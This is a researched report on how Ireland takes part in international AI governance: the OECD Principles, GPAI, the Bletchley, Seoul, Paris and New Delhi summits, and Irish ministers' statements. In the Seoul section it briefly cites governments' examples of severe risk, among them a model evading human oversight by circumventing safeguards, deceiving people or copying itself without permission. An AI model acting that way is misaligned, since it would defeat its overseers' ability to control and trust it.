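# Ireland in international AI governance: the AI summits, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

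## Which international AI forums does Ireland belong to, and what do the OECD and GPAI ask of it?

Ireland takes part in international AI governance mainly through four forums. The first is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. The second is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that began in 2020 and now works jointly with the OECD. The third is the AI summits, a looser series of intergovernmental meetings held at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The fourth is the United Nations, including agencies such as UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture.

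Almost all the AI texts that governments agree in these forums are non-binding. Ireland's binding AI rules come largely from the European Union, which also participates or signs in its own right in several of the same forums. Any account of what Ireland has agreed to therefore has to distinguish the Irish government's own actions from those of the EU, of which Ireland is one of 27 members.

Different ministers represent Ireland on different occasions. The Taoiseach, or prime minister, Micheál Martin, represented it at the Paris summit. Members of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, asked him in April 2025 to report on his attendance, as the Oireachtas (parliament) record *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows. The Department of Enterprise leads on AI policy and has had a junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, since early 2025. She told the Dáil that she was the first Irish minister of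 state with AI in her title, in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Dáil Éireann statements on "Maximising AI for our greater good"* (2025). Ireland also chose her to represent it at the New Delhi summit, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Minister Smyth to represent Ireland at India AI Summit*.

The Department of Foreign Affairs is also responsible for arguing for an ethical, human-rights-based approach to AI in multilateral bodies, according to the *AI – Here for Good* progress report, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's 2023 review of the national AI strategy. The review also mentions Ireland's support for UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in November 2021, and Ireland's work on AI in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.

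### What a signature commits Ireland to

Ireland and the European Union both signed the closing statement of the Paris summit, and CNW (2025), a Canadian press-release service, carried a list of signatories that names them separately. The Irish government therefore made its own pledge, separate from the EU's, and members of the Dáil can question a minister about it. If only the EU had signed, Ireland might have had some say beforehand through meetings of EU ministers, but its government would have promised nothing itself.

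All 27 EU members signed in Paris, so Ireland's signature mostly shows that it went along with the rest of the EU. Finding a distinctly Irish position means looking at what ministers said, or at texts that some EU members signed and others did not. Ministers' statements are harder to interpret in the second half of 2026, because Ireland holds the EU Council presidency and an Irish minister in the chair may be speaking for all the member states.

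Such a declaration creates no duty that a court could enforce, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. Its force is political. Other governments, opposition politicians and campaigners can quote the text back at a minister, and wording that states have already accepted is easier to write into a later treaty or law. How much political force it has depends on how specific the wording is. Others can check whether a government kept a promise to publish something by a given date, but a resolution to "support" or "encourage" something leaves the government to decide what counts.

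### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* is the formal name of the text usually known as the OECD AI Principles. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of principles drawn from it, as the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. It has two halves. The first sets out five values-based principles for the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate AI:

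- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- human-centred values and fairness, which since 2024 has carried a longer title naming the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy;
- transparency and explainability, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can contest its results;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The other half consists of five recommendations to governments. Governments should invest in AI research and development, foster data and computing infrastructure for AI, and shape a policy environment in which trustworthy AI can spread. They should also prepare workers for changes in the labour market and co-operate internationally.

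The OECD has revised the text twice since. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an "AI system". On 3 May 2024 it made larger changes in response to general-purpose AI and generative AI, which produces text or images on request. According to the OECD (2024), the new version deals more directly with privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information, and it had 47 adherents, including the EU.

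An OECD Recommendation carries slightly more weight than an ordinary declaration. The OECD Council adopts recommendations unanimously, but a recommendation does not apply to a member that abstains, so governments that dislike a proposal tend to abstain instead of voting against it. A member that does not abstain must at least examine whether the recommended measures suit it, and the other members expect it to try to carry them out. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI rules, describes the five recommendations as ones for adherents to implement in their national policies. The OECD's 2024 report to ministers (OECD, 2024) assessed how far adherents had implemented and publicised the Recommendation. A government that does poorly in such a report faces some embarrassment but no penalty.

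Ireland has belonged to the OECD since the organisation began in 1961. The Recommendation covers Ireland as a member, so it did not need to adhere separately. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists Ireland among the countries implementing the 2024 version. The EU is a separate adherent, so Ireland's commitment does not depend on the EU's.

One example of the Principles' reach into Irish policy is human-centred values and fairness, which asks those who run AI systems to respect human rights, including equality and non-discrimination. The first of three core principles in Ireland's July 2021 national strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, is a "human-centric approach to the application of AI". Two of the strategy's actions follow fairly directly from that. One is the diplomatic task of the Department of Foreign Affairs, and the other asks the department responsible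 for equality to consider AI in a planned review of equality legislation. In 2023, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment listed both as "in progress", and listed joining GPAI and publishing a roadmap for technical standards as complete. Of these four actions, the equality review was the one that might have given someone in Ireland a new legal claim.

The Irish strategy could have taken the term "human-centric" from either the OECD or an expert group of the European Commission, which was working out the EU's ethical approach to AI at about the same time. The group's vice-chair was an Irish academic, Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork. The strategy's strands on innovation, infrastructure, governance and skills address four of the OECD's five recommendations to governments, and membership of GPAI addresses the fifth. Ireland would probably have written most of those strands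 without the OECD, which suggests that the Recommendation requires little extra of a country like Ireland.

### What the OECD found when it looked at Ireland

The OECD's most detailed account of Irish AI policy is a country note in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2025). The OECD ran a survey and interviews across the member states in 2024 and wrote a note on each, assessing progress against an EU plan to promote AI development and investment. The EU partly funded the work.

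The note found that Ireland's AI strategy has no budget of its own. Departments fund AI separately, often through programmes that also cover other things, so total state spending on AI is hard to determine. The note gives partial figures. Science Foundation Ireland, then the main research funder, put €197 million into AI research between 2018 and 2023, of which €131 million went to its research centres and €26 million to centres that train postgraduate students. A separate innovation fund committed €162.5 million to 46 projects involving AI, machine learning or robotics.

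Many applications in particular sectors were still pilots. The government had refreshed the strategy in November 2024, adding work on the EU's AI Act, an awareness campaign for small firms and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI systems under regulators' supervision.

The note is best read as an inventory. It gives no score or ranking, relies on what governments reported, and covers almost no diplomacy. Many of its funding entries are "Not reported". It is useful evidence of what Ireland does at home under headings that resemble the OECD's, but weak evidence that the OECD's Principles caused any of it.

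### GPAI, and how Ireland got in

GPAI grew out of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, under its Canadian and French presidencies, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). It started in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as founding members. It was meant to put experts to work on practical projects in the spirit of the OECD Principles. They worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, while a Council of ministers set the direction.

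Ireland was not a founding member of GPAI, and it almost certainly joined in its own right. Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, reported in 2022 that Ireland was a member "by virtue of its membership of the EU", but GPAI's *Community* page, from before the merger with the OECD, lists Ireland and the European Union as separate members. The 2021 strategy also gave two Irish departments the task of joining GPAI, which would have made no sense if the EU's founding seat had already covered Ireland. In a Dáil answer in May 2023, the government still listed joining GPAI among the Department of Enterprise's achievements (Oireachtas, 2023).

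The EU's membership of GPAI does not automatically make its member states members. The EU belonged from the start, but ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that Spain, the Netherlands and Poland joined in December 2020. When GPAI had 25 members, the number Silicon Republic gave, only 12 of the EU's 27 states were among them. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania are still not members.

Ireland very likely joined GPAI at its Paris summit on 11 November 2021. The Department gives the year as 2021, and the strategy of July 2021 still listed joining as a future step, so Ireland must have joined in the second half of that year. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported that GPAI admitted Israel and four other countries at the summit and turned down four more, but it didn't name the others. Kurzy.cz's *Czech Republic joins Global Partnership for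 Artificial Intelligence* (2022) listed Ireland among 25 members in January 2022. That list includes six countries that had joined since 2020, one more than the five Al-Monitor reported, so one country joined on another date, and it could have been Ireland.

The rules that GPAI (2021) published that month required an applicant to endorse the values in the OECD Recommendation and send a letter of intent signed by a minister-level official or an ambassador. A steering committee then assessed the country's record on responsible AI and the quality of its experts, and the Council decided by a two-thirds vote. The four rejections suggest that the process was more than a formality.

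In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. Membership grew from 29 to the present 46 countries plus the EU, mainly because the remaining OECD members joined. Ireland would presumably have become a member then anyway, so applying in 2021 brought it in about three years earlier. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, the partnership now has a ministerial Council, a Plenary that meets twice a year to approve the work programme and endorse policy papers, and a smaller Steering Group. Admitting a new member requires consensus, so Ireland could in principle block one.

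The demands on members are light. A country that applies today must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it plays an active part in responsible AI at home and abroad, and be able to nominate competent experts. It also pays €20,000 a year. None of this would require Ireland to change a law.

### Irish experts, and whether there is an Irish position

The best-documented Irish participant is Edward McDonnell, director of CeADAR, Ireland's national centre for applied AI. Silicon Republic described him as the first Irish person to receive a GPAI appointment, and GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2022) lists him among the group's 42 experts. The group had three projects that year. The first was an online portal to match small firms that know little about AI with suppliers who could help them, including an index to grade each firm's readiness. The second was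 a guide to intellectual property for companies working with AI, which the group revised after eight companies reviewed it. The third collected examples of AI in farming.

This was close to CeADAR's own work, since the Irish government had made the centre a contact point for small firms seeking help with AI. McDonnell's own contribution is less clear. The six project leaders came from elsewhere, and the group named France, Germany, Singapore and Poland as the countries testing the portal.

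Irish involvement was also uneven. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2022) says that every member nominated one or two experts to that group, but none of the 36 experts it lists is from Ireland.

Several other Irish or Ireland-based people have worked in these forums, mostly not as representatives of the state. O'Sullivan represents the European Union at GPAI, according to the Government of Ireland's *Barry O'Sullivan*. Barry O'Brien, an IBM executive, helped draft the 2019 OECD Principles and became the business nominee to GPAI's Steering Group for 2025, according to the OECD's *Barry O'Brien* profile. Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin served on the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body, according to the Government of Ireland's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*. Ciarán Seoighe of the state funding agency Research Ireland comes closest to being a national nominee.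 He holds the Irish place on the panel advising the scientific report that grew out of the summits, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*.

Even McDonnell did not speak for Ireland at GPAI. Its rules at the time required experts, including government nominees, to serve as individuals, and its working-group reports carried a disclaimer that they did not necessarily represent members' official views. His work is evidence that Ireland supplied expertise, one of the things GPAI asks for, but not of what the Irish government wanted GPAI to do.

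There is very little evidence of what Ireland itself has argued for in GPAI. The Department's 2023 review called Ireland "an active participant" but named no proposal that Ireland had made there. Ireland's general position, that AI should respect human rights and keep people at the centre, is also GPAI's founding premise, so it does not distinguish Ireland from other members.

GPAI's Council held its most recent ministerial meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI summit there. Ministers from Singapore and Korea chaired it. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) reports that the Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. Ministers and heads of delegation also set priorities for future work, including better data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a policy toolkit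 for countries outside the partnership, and wider use of the voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers that began under Japan's G7 presidency. Smyth was due in New Delhi that week for the summit, but the summary of the Council meeting attributes every view to ministers and heads of delegation collectively and does not record who represented Ireland or whether they spoke.

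## What did Ireland sign at Bletchley Park, and was it at the Seoul summit?

Ireland agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in its own name in November 2023. It signed nothing at the follow-up summit in Seoul six months later, and there appears to be no public record of an Irish minister, official or ambassador attending.

### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, and published the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it along with the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of the countries represented, which includes Ireland separately from the EU, but it has no signatures. A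 Reuters report in The Irish Times, *Global AI safety summit publishes Bletchley Declaration*, counted Ireland among the signatories.

The Bletchley Declaration opens with familiar concerns such as bias, privacy and human oversight. Most of the rest is about frontier AI, which the governments defined as highly capable general-purpose models, and narrower systems that could cause harm, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. They worried about deliberate misuse and about losing control of systems that do not behave as people intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". These warnings are much more specific than the OECD Principles' general call for AI to be robust,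 secure and safe.

The governments agreed that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. They also encouraged companies to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes this as a call on developers to submit their models for safety testing. The governments' wording is weaker, because a company could meet it by testing its own models. Nothing in the text requires a company to hold back a model that fails.

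The governments also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to each develop policies based on those risks, with better evaluation methods, testing tools and public-sector expertise. They accepted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

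Ireland could have agreed to everything in the Bletchley Declaration without changing anything at home. The declaration has no threshold at which a model counts as too dangerous, no deadline apart from the next meeting, no budget and no way of checking what governments do. It doesn't mention military uses of AI or limit how powerful a model companies may build. The governments also agreed that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation.

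The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Ireland contributed to it. Ciarán Seoighe already represented Ireland on the advisory panel for the interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Seoighe told Silicon Republic, in *'The stakes are high'* (2025), that he acted as a conduit for Irish academics, among them Barry O'Sullivan, Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University and Susan Leavy of University College Dublin. He said Ireland objected that individual human rights got too little attention in early drafts, and that the British team running the project changed later versions. Leavy then joined the core writing group.

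This is Seoighe's own account, and the change was small, as he said himself. Still, it is a rare account of a specific Irish objection to an international AI text and its outcome. Ireland was still among the countries that nominated panel members for Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy.

### What Dara Calleary did at Bletchley Park

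Dara Calleary, then the junior minister for digital policy at the Department of Enterprise, represented Ireland. He told the Dáil in a written answer on 23 November 2023 that he went at the invitation of Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary (Oireachtas record, 2023). He took part in two roundtables, one on the risks of integrating frontier AI into society and the other on what the international community should do about AI's risks and opportunities, including where countries could usefully do research together.

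He also had a bilateral meeting with Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and information technology, whose country was about to host a GPAI meeting and a G20 meeting. He spoke less formally with Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digitisation, and George Freeman, the UK science minister. Spain held the EU Council presidency at the time and was trying to close negotiations on the AI Act, so Artigas was probably the most useful person there for an Irish minister with views on that law to talk to.

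Calleary told the Dáil that Ireland's work on the AI Act and in international forums emphasised "ethical, person centred development and deployment of AI" and the involvement of many kinds of stakeholder, aims with which few governments at Bletchley Park would have disagreed. He had said much the same before he left, in the Irish Government's *Minister Calleary to attend AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park* (2023), where he also described the summit as a chance to compare approaches while the AI Act was still being negotiated.

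He told the Dáil that the declaration recognised a consensus on the opportunities and risks of "particular uses of AI", together with the need to collaborate on frontier safety. But the declaration's distinctive claim is that the capabilities of the models themselves can be dangerous, whatever their intended use. The AI Act classifies the risks of most systems by use, and Irish officials were working with that framework every day. His wording may reflect this, or it may just be loose drafting. He offered no view on catastrophic harm, or on who should test frontier models.

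Calleary was firmer on regulation in general. In a Seanad debate the day before, recorded in the Oireachtas' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023), one senator warned against rushing to regulate, because criminals would always stay a step ahead. Calleary replied that governments that did not regulate would be "101 steps behind companies". He also told senators that Irish officials were negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that states would be able to ratify, and that Ireland supported its basis in human rights, democracy and the rule of law. At that point Ireland was putting more work into binding rules in Europe than into the new summits.

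### Was Ireland "one of only six countries" invited?

In *Digital Minister Dara Calleary TD*, an early 2024 interview with Ciarán Galway of the Irish magazine *eolas*, Calleary said Ireland had been "one of only six countries to be asked" to Bletchley Park and called this a testament to its standing in the international AI community. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, since 28 countries attended.

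His meaning is clear from the Seanad debate, where, according to the Oireachtas record, he said that Ireland was "one of only six EU countries invited to take part". That matches the list of countries represented, whose EU members were France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The list covers only the countries that came, so the UK could have invited another EU member that declined.

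The corrected claim still reflects fairly well on Ireland, by far the smallest of the six, but it is weaker evidence of Ireland's standing in AI than Calleary suggested. The UK could have invited Ireland because it is the UK's nearest neighbour, or because Google and Facebook each employ thousands of people there, without having any view on Irish AI policy.

### What governments signed in Seoul

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The organisers billed it as a "mini summit", and CSIS reported lower attendance than at Bletchley Park. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, contains the texts that each group agreed.

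| Text | Who agreed to it | EU members in their own name | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent on AI safety science, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | France, Germany, Italy | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | No |

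Ireland's absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration means little, because 17 other countries from Bletchley Park did not sign it either. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement means more, because 25 of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park signed that, all except Brazil, China and Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand also signed. China took part in Seoul in person without signing, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

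### Was anyone from Ireland there?

The co-hosts' list of participants, in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes 20 governments but not Ireland. The list is probably incomplete, so it doesn't settle whether Ireland attended. It omits eight countries that signed the Ministerial Statement, including the Netherlands, Kenya and Chile. These countries may have attended without being listed, or signed without attending.

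Japan's communications ministry published its own list of the main governments at the ministers' session, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), and Ireland is not on it either. Calleary was certainly not in Seoul. According to his official diary, the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Calleary* (2024), he spent 21 May at a data and AI event, recording video messages and meeting his department's managers. On 22 May he had the committee stage of a bill on grants for very small firms, a taskforce on small business and an evening of votes.

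The diary covers only one minister, so an official or someone from the Irish embassy could have attended without anyone recording it. But there seems to be no mention of this in government statements or parliamentary questions.

Ireland was probably invited to Seoul. CSIS wrote that the summit followed the same invitation list as Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers also described the ministers' session as including 30 countries that were taking part in Bengio's scientific report. The 27 signatories plus Brazil, China and Ireland make exactly 30, so the organisers were very likely counting Ireland. The programme could suggest that Ireland attended, but it described the session as planned, and the participants list is better evidence of who came.

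The government does not seem to have explained Ireland's absence. European elections little more than two weeks later might have kept ministers at home, although the other five EU members at Bletchley Park faced the same elections and all signed.

### Why some trackers list Ireland anyway

Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* lists Ireland and every other EU member among the countries implementing the leaders' declaration, although of these only France, Germany and Italy signed for themselves. The tracker evidently counts the EU's signature as covering all 27 member states. Its description of the event correctly gives the signatories as ten countries and the EU. A declaration's own list of signatories is a more reliable guide to what Ireland agreed to than this sort of database.

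### What Ireland did not sign

The main thing Ireland missed was the work on thresholds for severe risk. In the Ministerial Statement, governments planned to work with companies, academics and campaign groups to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without steps to reduce them. They also planned to define the capabilities that could take a model to that level, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK Government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

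The ministers gave two examples. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These examples are much more specific than the concerns in the Bletchley Declaration, and a tester could at least try to measure them.

The signatories also accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of potentially dangerous models developed in their countries. This matters less to Ireland, which has no frontier developer. The signatories planned to share testing methods and data through their AI safety institutes.

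Ireland's absence did not break any commitment, but it left Ireland with no stated role in working out the thresholds. Capability thresholds appeared again in the call on frontier AI that Ireland signed in September 2026.

The EU's signature covers some of the gap. It commits the EU's institutions to take part, and if they later wrote such thresholds into EU law, the rules would apply in Ireland whether or not an Irish minister had been in Seoul. But the EU can only promise what it has the power to do. It could not, for example, promise that the Irish government would pay for research on frontier safety. A note in the Bletchley Declaration similarly counts international organisations as "countries" only within their own legislative or executive competences. The five member states that signed alongside the EU presumably thought their own signatures added something.

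### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK and the United States announced the first ones around the time of Bletchley Park. In the Statement of Intent annexed to the Seoul Declaration, leaders said they wanted to link these institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the European Office of Cyprus, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

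Ireland has no institute of its own to send to the network, so it is represented only indirectly, through the EU's seat. The European Commission's AI Office, set up under the AI Act, holds that seat. EU membership does not prevent a country from having a separate seat, since France is represented both by its own institute and through the EU. A separate seat does not depend on having signed the Statement of Intent in Seoul either. Kenya belongs to the network although it did not sign, while Germany and Italy signed and have no separate seat.

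The network has since moved towards the technical side of testing. According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after talks in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. The network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first best-practice guide, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out what a model can really do and make their results comparable. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the same ten members as in 2024.

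That same month, Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2026) welcomed Paul Byrne as chief executive of the new AI Office of Ireland. The office is part of the system that implements the EU's AI rules in Irish law, and it is not a member of the network.

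## What did Ireland argue for at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

In Paris in February 2025, Ireland argued for AI rules that protect people's rights without overburdening companies. In New Delhi a year later, its ministers talked mostly about adopting AI and about trade. Ireland signed the main text at both summits.

### The Paris statement and the two refusals

France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It ended with the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including Ireland, along with the EU and the African Union Commission.

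The signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without a few firms dominating the market; good outcomes for workers; environmental sustainability; and closer international coordination. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network to study AI's effects on jobs. Founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI, but signing the statement did not by itself commit Ireland to fund it.

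The statement contains little about dangerous models. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before Paris, but the Paris text contains none. The signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a US group campaigning on extreme AI risks, criticised a leaked draft for lacking "concrete proposals" to keep powerful systems controllable, according to The Journal's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on 'ethical' AI*.

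The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The Law Gazette reported that the US declined to give its reasons, so the best guide to them is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that overregulation would deter innovators from taking risks and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms, according to *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

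The British government had almost the opposite complaint. Twycross (2025), a UK minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, and the UK did sign separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

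### What Irish ministers said about regulation

Before the summit, Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, told the Dáil in a written reply that the government fully supported EU "guardrails" to keep AI trustworthy and centred on people. He was talking about rules within the EU, where the AI Act was already in force. His only comment on the rest of the world was that the summit would be a chance to discuss where countries needed to collaborate further. RTÉ's *Ireland to voice support for AI guardrails at summit* nevertheless presented his support for guardrails as the message Ireland would take to Paris.

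The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, put more emphasis on the drawbacks of regulation. In Paris he said that the EU risked being left behind if the only regulation of AI came from Europe, according to RTÉ's *Martin warns AI innovation needs to be balanced with regulation*. RTÉ's paraphrase could mean either that Europe should regulate less or that other countries should regulate more. His quoted remarks suggest that he favoured narrower regulation. He described, with apparent approval, a dinner where leaders discussed regulating specific areas, such as the protection of children and democracy, while giving Europe an environment for innovation to match that of the United States. The Journal reported that when reporters asked him about the rush to deregulate, he said it was fair to say that a "rebalancing" was under way in Europe.

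He was clearer when he reported back to the Dáil on 29 April. He said he had called in Paris for an approach that "does not stifle entrepreneurship or over-burden innovative firms with regulation", according to the Oireachtas record. He also wanted to protect children online, prevent AI from widening digital and gender divides, and defend freedom of expression. He said Ireland would be a strong voice in Europe for "innovation-friendly rules for trustworthy AI".

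Burke and Martin described the same policy with different emphases. Neither named a rule the EU should drop or one other countries should adopt, and almost any government at the summit could have said it wanted balance.

The junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth (2025), was more specific in *Maximising AI for our greater good*, the script of her speeches for a Dáil debate a week after the summit. She argued that Ireland would benefit from the "closest possible regulatory convergence" between European and American rules on digital technology, including AI, and promised strong support for the European Commission's drive for simpler and lighter rules.

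Ireland has a reason to want this. Smyth noted that 15 of the 25 very large platforms and search engines covered by the EU's Digital Services Act were established in Ireland, so a dispute between Brussels and Washington over technology rules could be expensive for the country. John Clancy, founder of the Irish company Galvia AI, also saw an opportunity. He said that Europe had "probably over-regulated" and that Ireland could be a halfway house between the two sides, according to RTÉ's *AI Summit highlights divisions in Europe and US tech regulation*.

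In February 2025, convergence would most likely have meant the EU loosening its rules rather than the US tightening its own, because President Trump had just revoked his predecessor's executive orders on AI risks and Vance had used his speech to attack European regulation. Smyth did not say this, and in the same script she promised a well-resourced implementation of the AI Act.

### The arguments in the Dáil

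Six members of the Dáil asked the Taoiseach to report on the Paris summit. His opening report did not mention the statement Ireland had signed there. The first deputy to respond said the statement sounded wonderful and asked what the plan was for delivering it in Ireland.

Malcolm Byrne, a member of Martin's party, Fianna Fáil, called the AI Act a very good start and asked how its principles could apply globally. The uses of AI he feared included social credit scoring in China, the Israeli military's use of AI in Palestine, and Iran's use of it to enforce its hijab law. He also worried that a few people who controlled technology companies would set the agenda, and he wanted Ireland to take a lead.

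Martin praised Byrne's summary and described a world divided between authoritarian governments on one side and democracies and institutions such as the EU on the other. He credited the EU with the first modern law to attempt a balance between innovation and regulation. But he didn't say how Ireland would help spread the law's principles, and he named no forum or treaty for doing so. His division is also a poor match for the list of Paris signatories, which includes China but not the United States or Britain.

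Another deputy accused the government of being "drunk on the propaganda of big tech", citing a plan to let students use AI in project work for the Leaving Certificate, the final school exam. The deputy said this would favour families who could pay for better tools. Deputy Rose Conway-Walsh asked why the government had not made its bill on AI regulation a priority, when nobody yet knew which authorities would enforce the AI Act or what the penalties would be. She also feared that data centres would rely on new gas and oil power plants.

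Martin replied that "nobody is drunk on anything". He argued that AI had arrived whether Ireland liked it or not, and that the country could either ignore it or try to harness it. He compared the worries to earlier ones about the printing press and television, and accepted that AI needed a regulatory framework. He told deputies that the AI guidance being prepared for schools would not cover state exams. He also said Ireland had to work out how to supply the energy for the AI revolution, and he did not answer the question about the bill.

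The exam plan is weak evidence that technology companies had captured Irish foreign policy. Smyth's remark about convergence with the United States would have been better evidence for the critics to cite, although a government worried about jobs and tax revenue might have taken the same position without the companies persuading it.

### The data protection authorities' declaration

Ireland's Data Protection Commission signed a separate joint statement in Paris on 11 February with the data protection authorities of Australia, South Korea, France and Britain. Commissioner Dale Sunderland signed for Ireland at an event hosted by the OECD, according to the Commission's *Data protection authorities sign joint declaration on AI* (2025). The French authority, the CNIL, published the full text as *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025).

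The five authorities committed themselves to:

- develop a shared understanding of when companies may lawfully use personal data to train AI, whether on the basis of consent, a contract, a "legitimate interest" or some other ground;
- exchange information on proportionate safety measures and keep them up to date;
- monitor the technical and social effects of AI;
- reduce legal uncertainty, for example through regulatory sandboxes;
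- work more closely with the authorities for competition, consumer protection and intellectual property.

The Data Protection Commission's signature could not commit the Irish government to a policy. The government could not have ordered the Commission to sign or to stay away either, because EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent and forbids them to take instructions from ministers. In Britain, the information commissioner, John Edwards, signed the authorities' declaration on the day that his government refused to sign the summit statement.

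The regulator's promise is narrower than the government's, but it could have more practical effect. The Data Protection Commission can already investigate and fine companies, and it supervises many of the largest technology firms because their European headquarters are in Ireland. If it and its counterparts agree on what makes training data lawful, that could influence how it handles actual cases. But the text sets no deadline and gives no agreed answer on any of the legal grounds, and the courts ultimately decide what the law means. Support for the text did grow, and twenty authorities, including Ireland's, signed it in Seoul in September 2025, according to the CNIL.

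### Two ministers in New Delhi

Ireland had two ministers in India for the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Smyth was there from 17 to 20 February to represent Ireland at the summit. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Niamh Smyth to represent Ireland at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), she planned to highlight Ireland's ambition to speed up businesses' use of AI and its progress in implementing the AI Act, and to "reassert" its commitment to protecting its citizens while promoting innovation. Afterwards she said, in equally general terms, that success depended on combining rapid progress with trust and accountability, according to the department's *Ireland's International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month* (2026).

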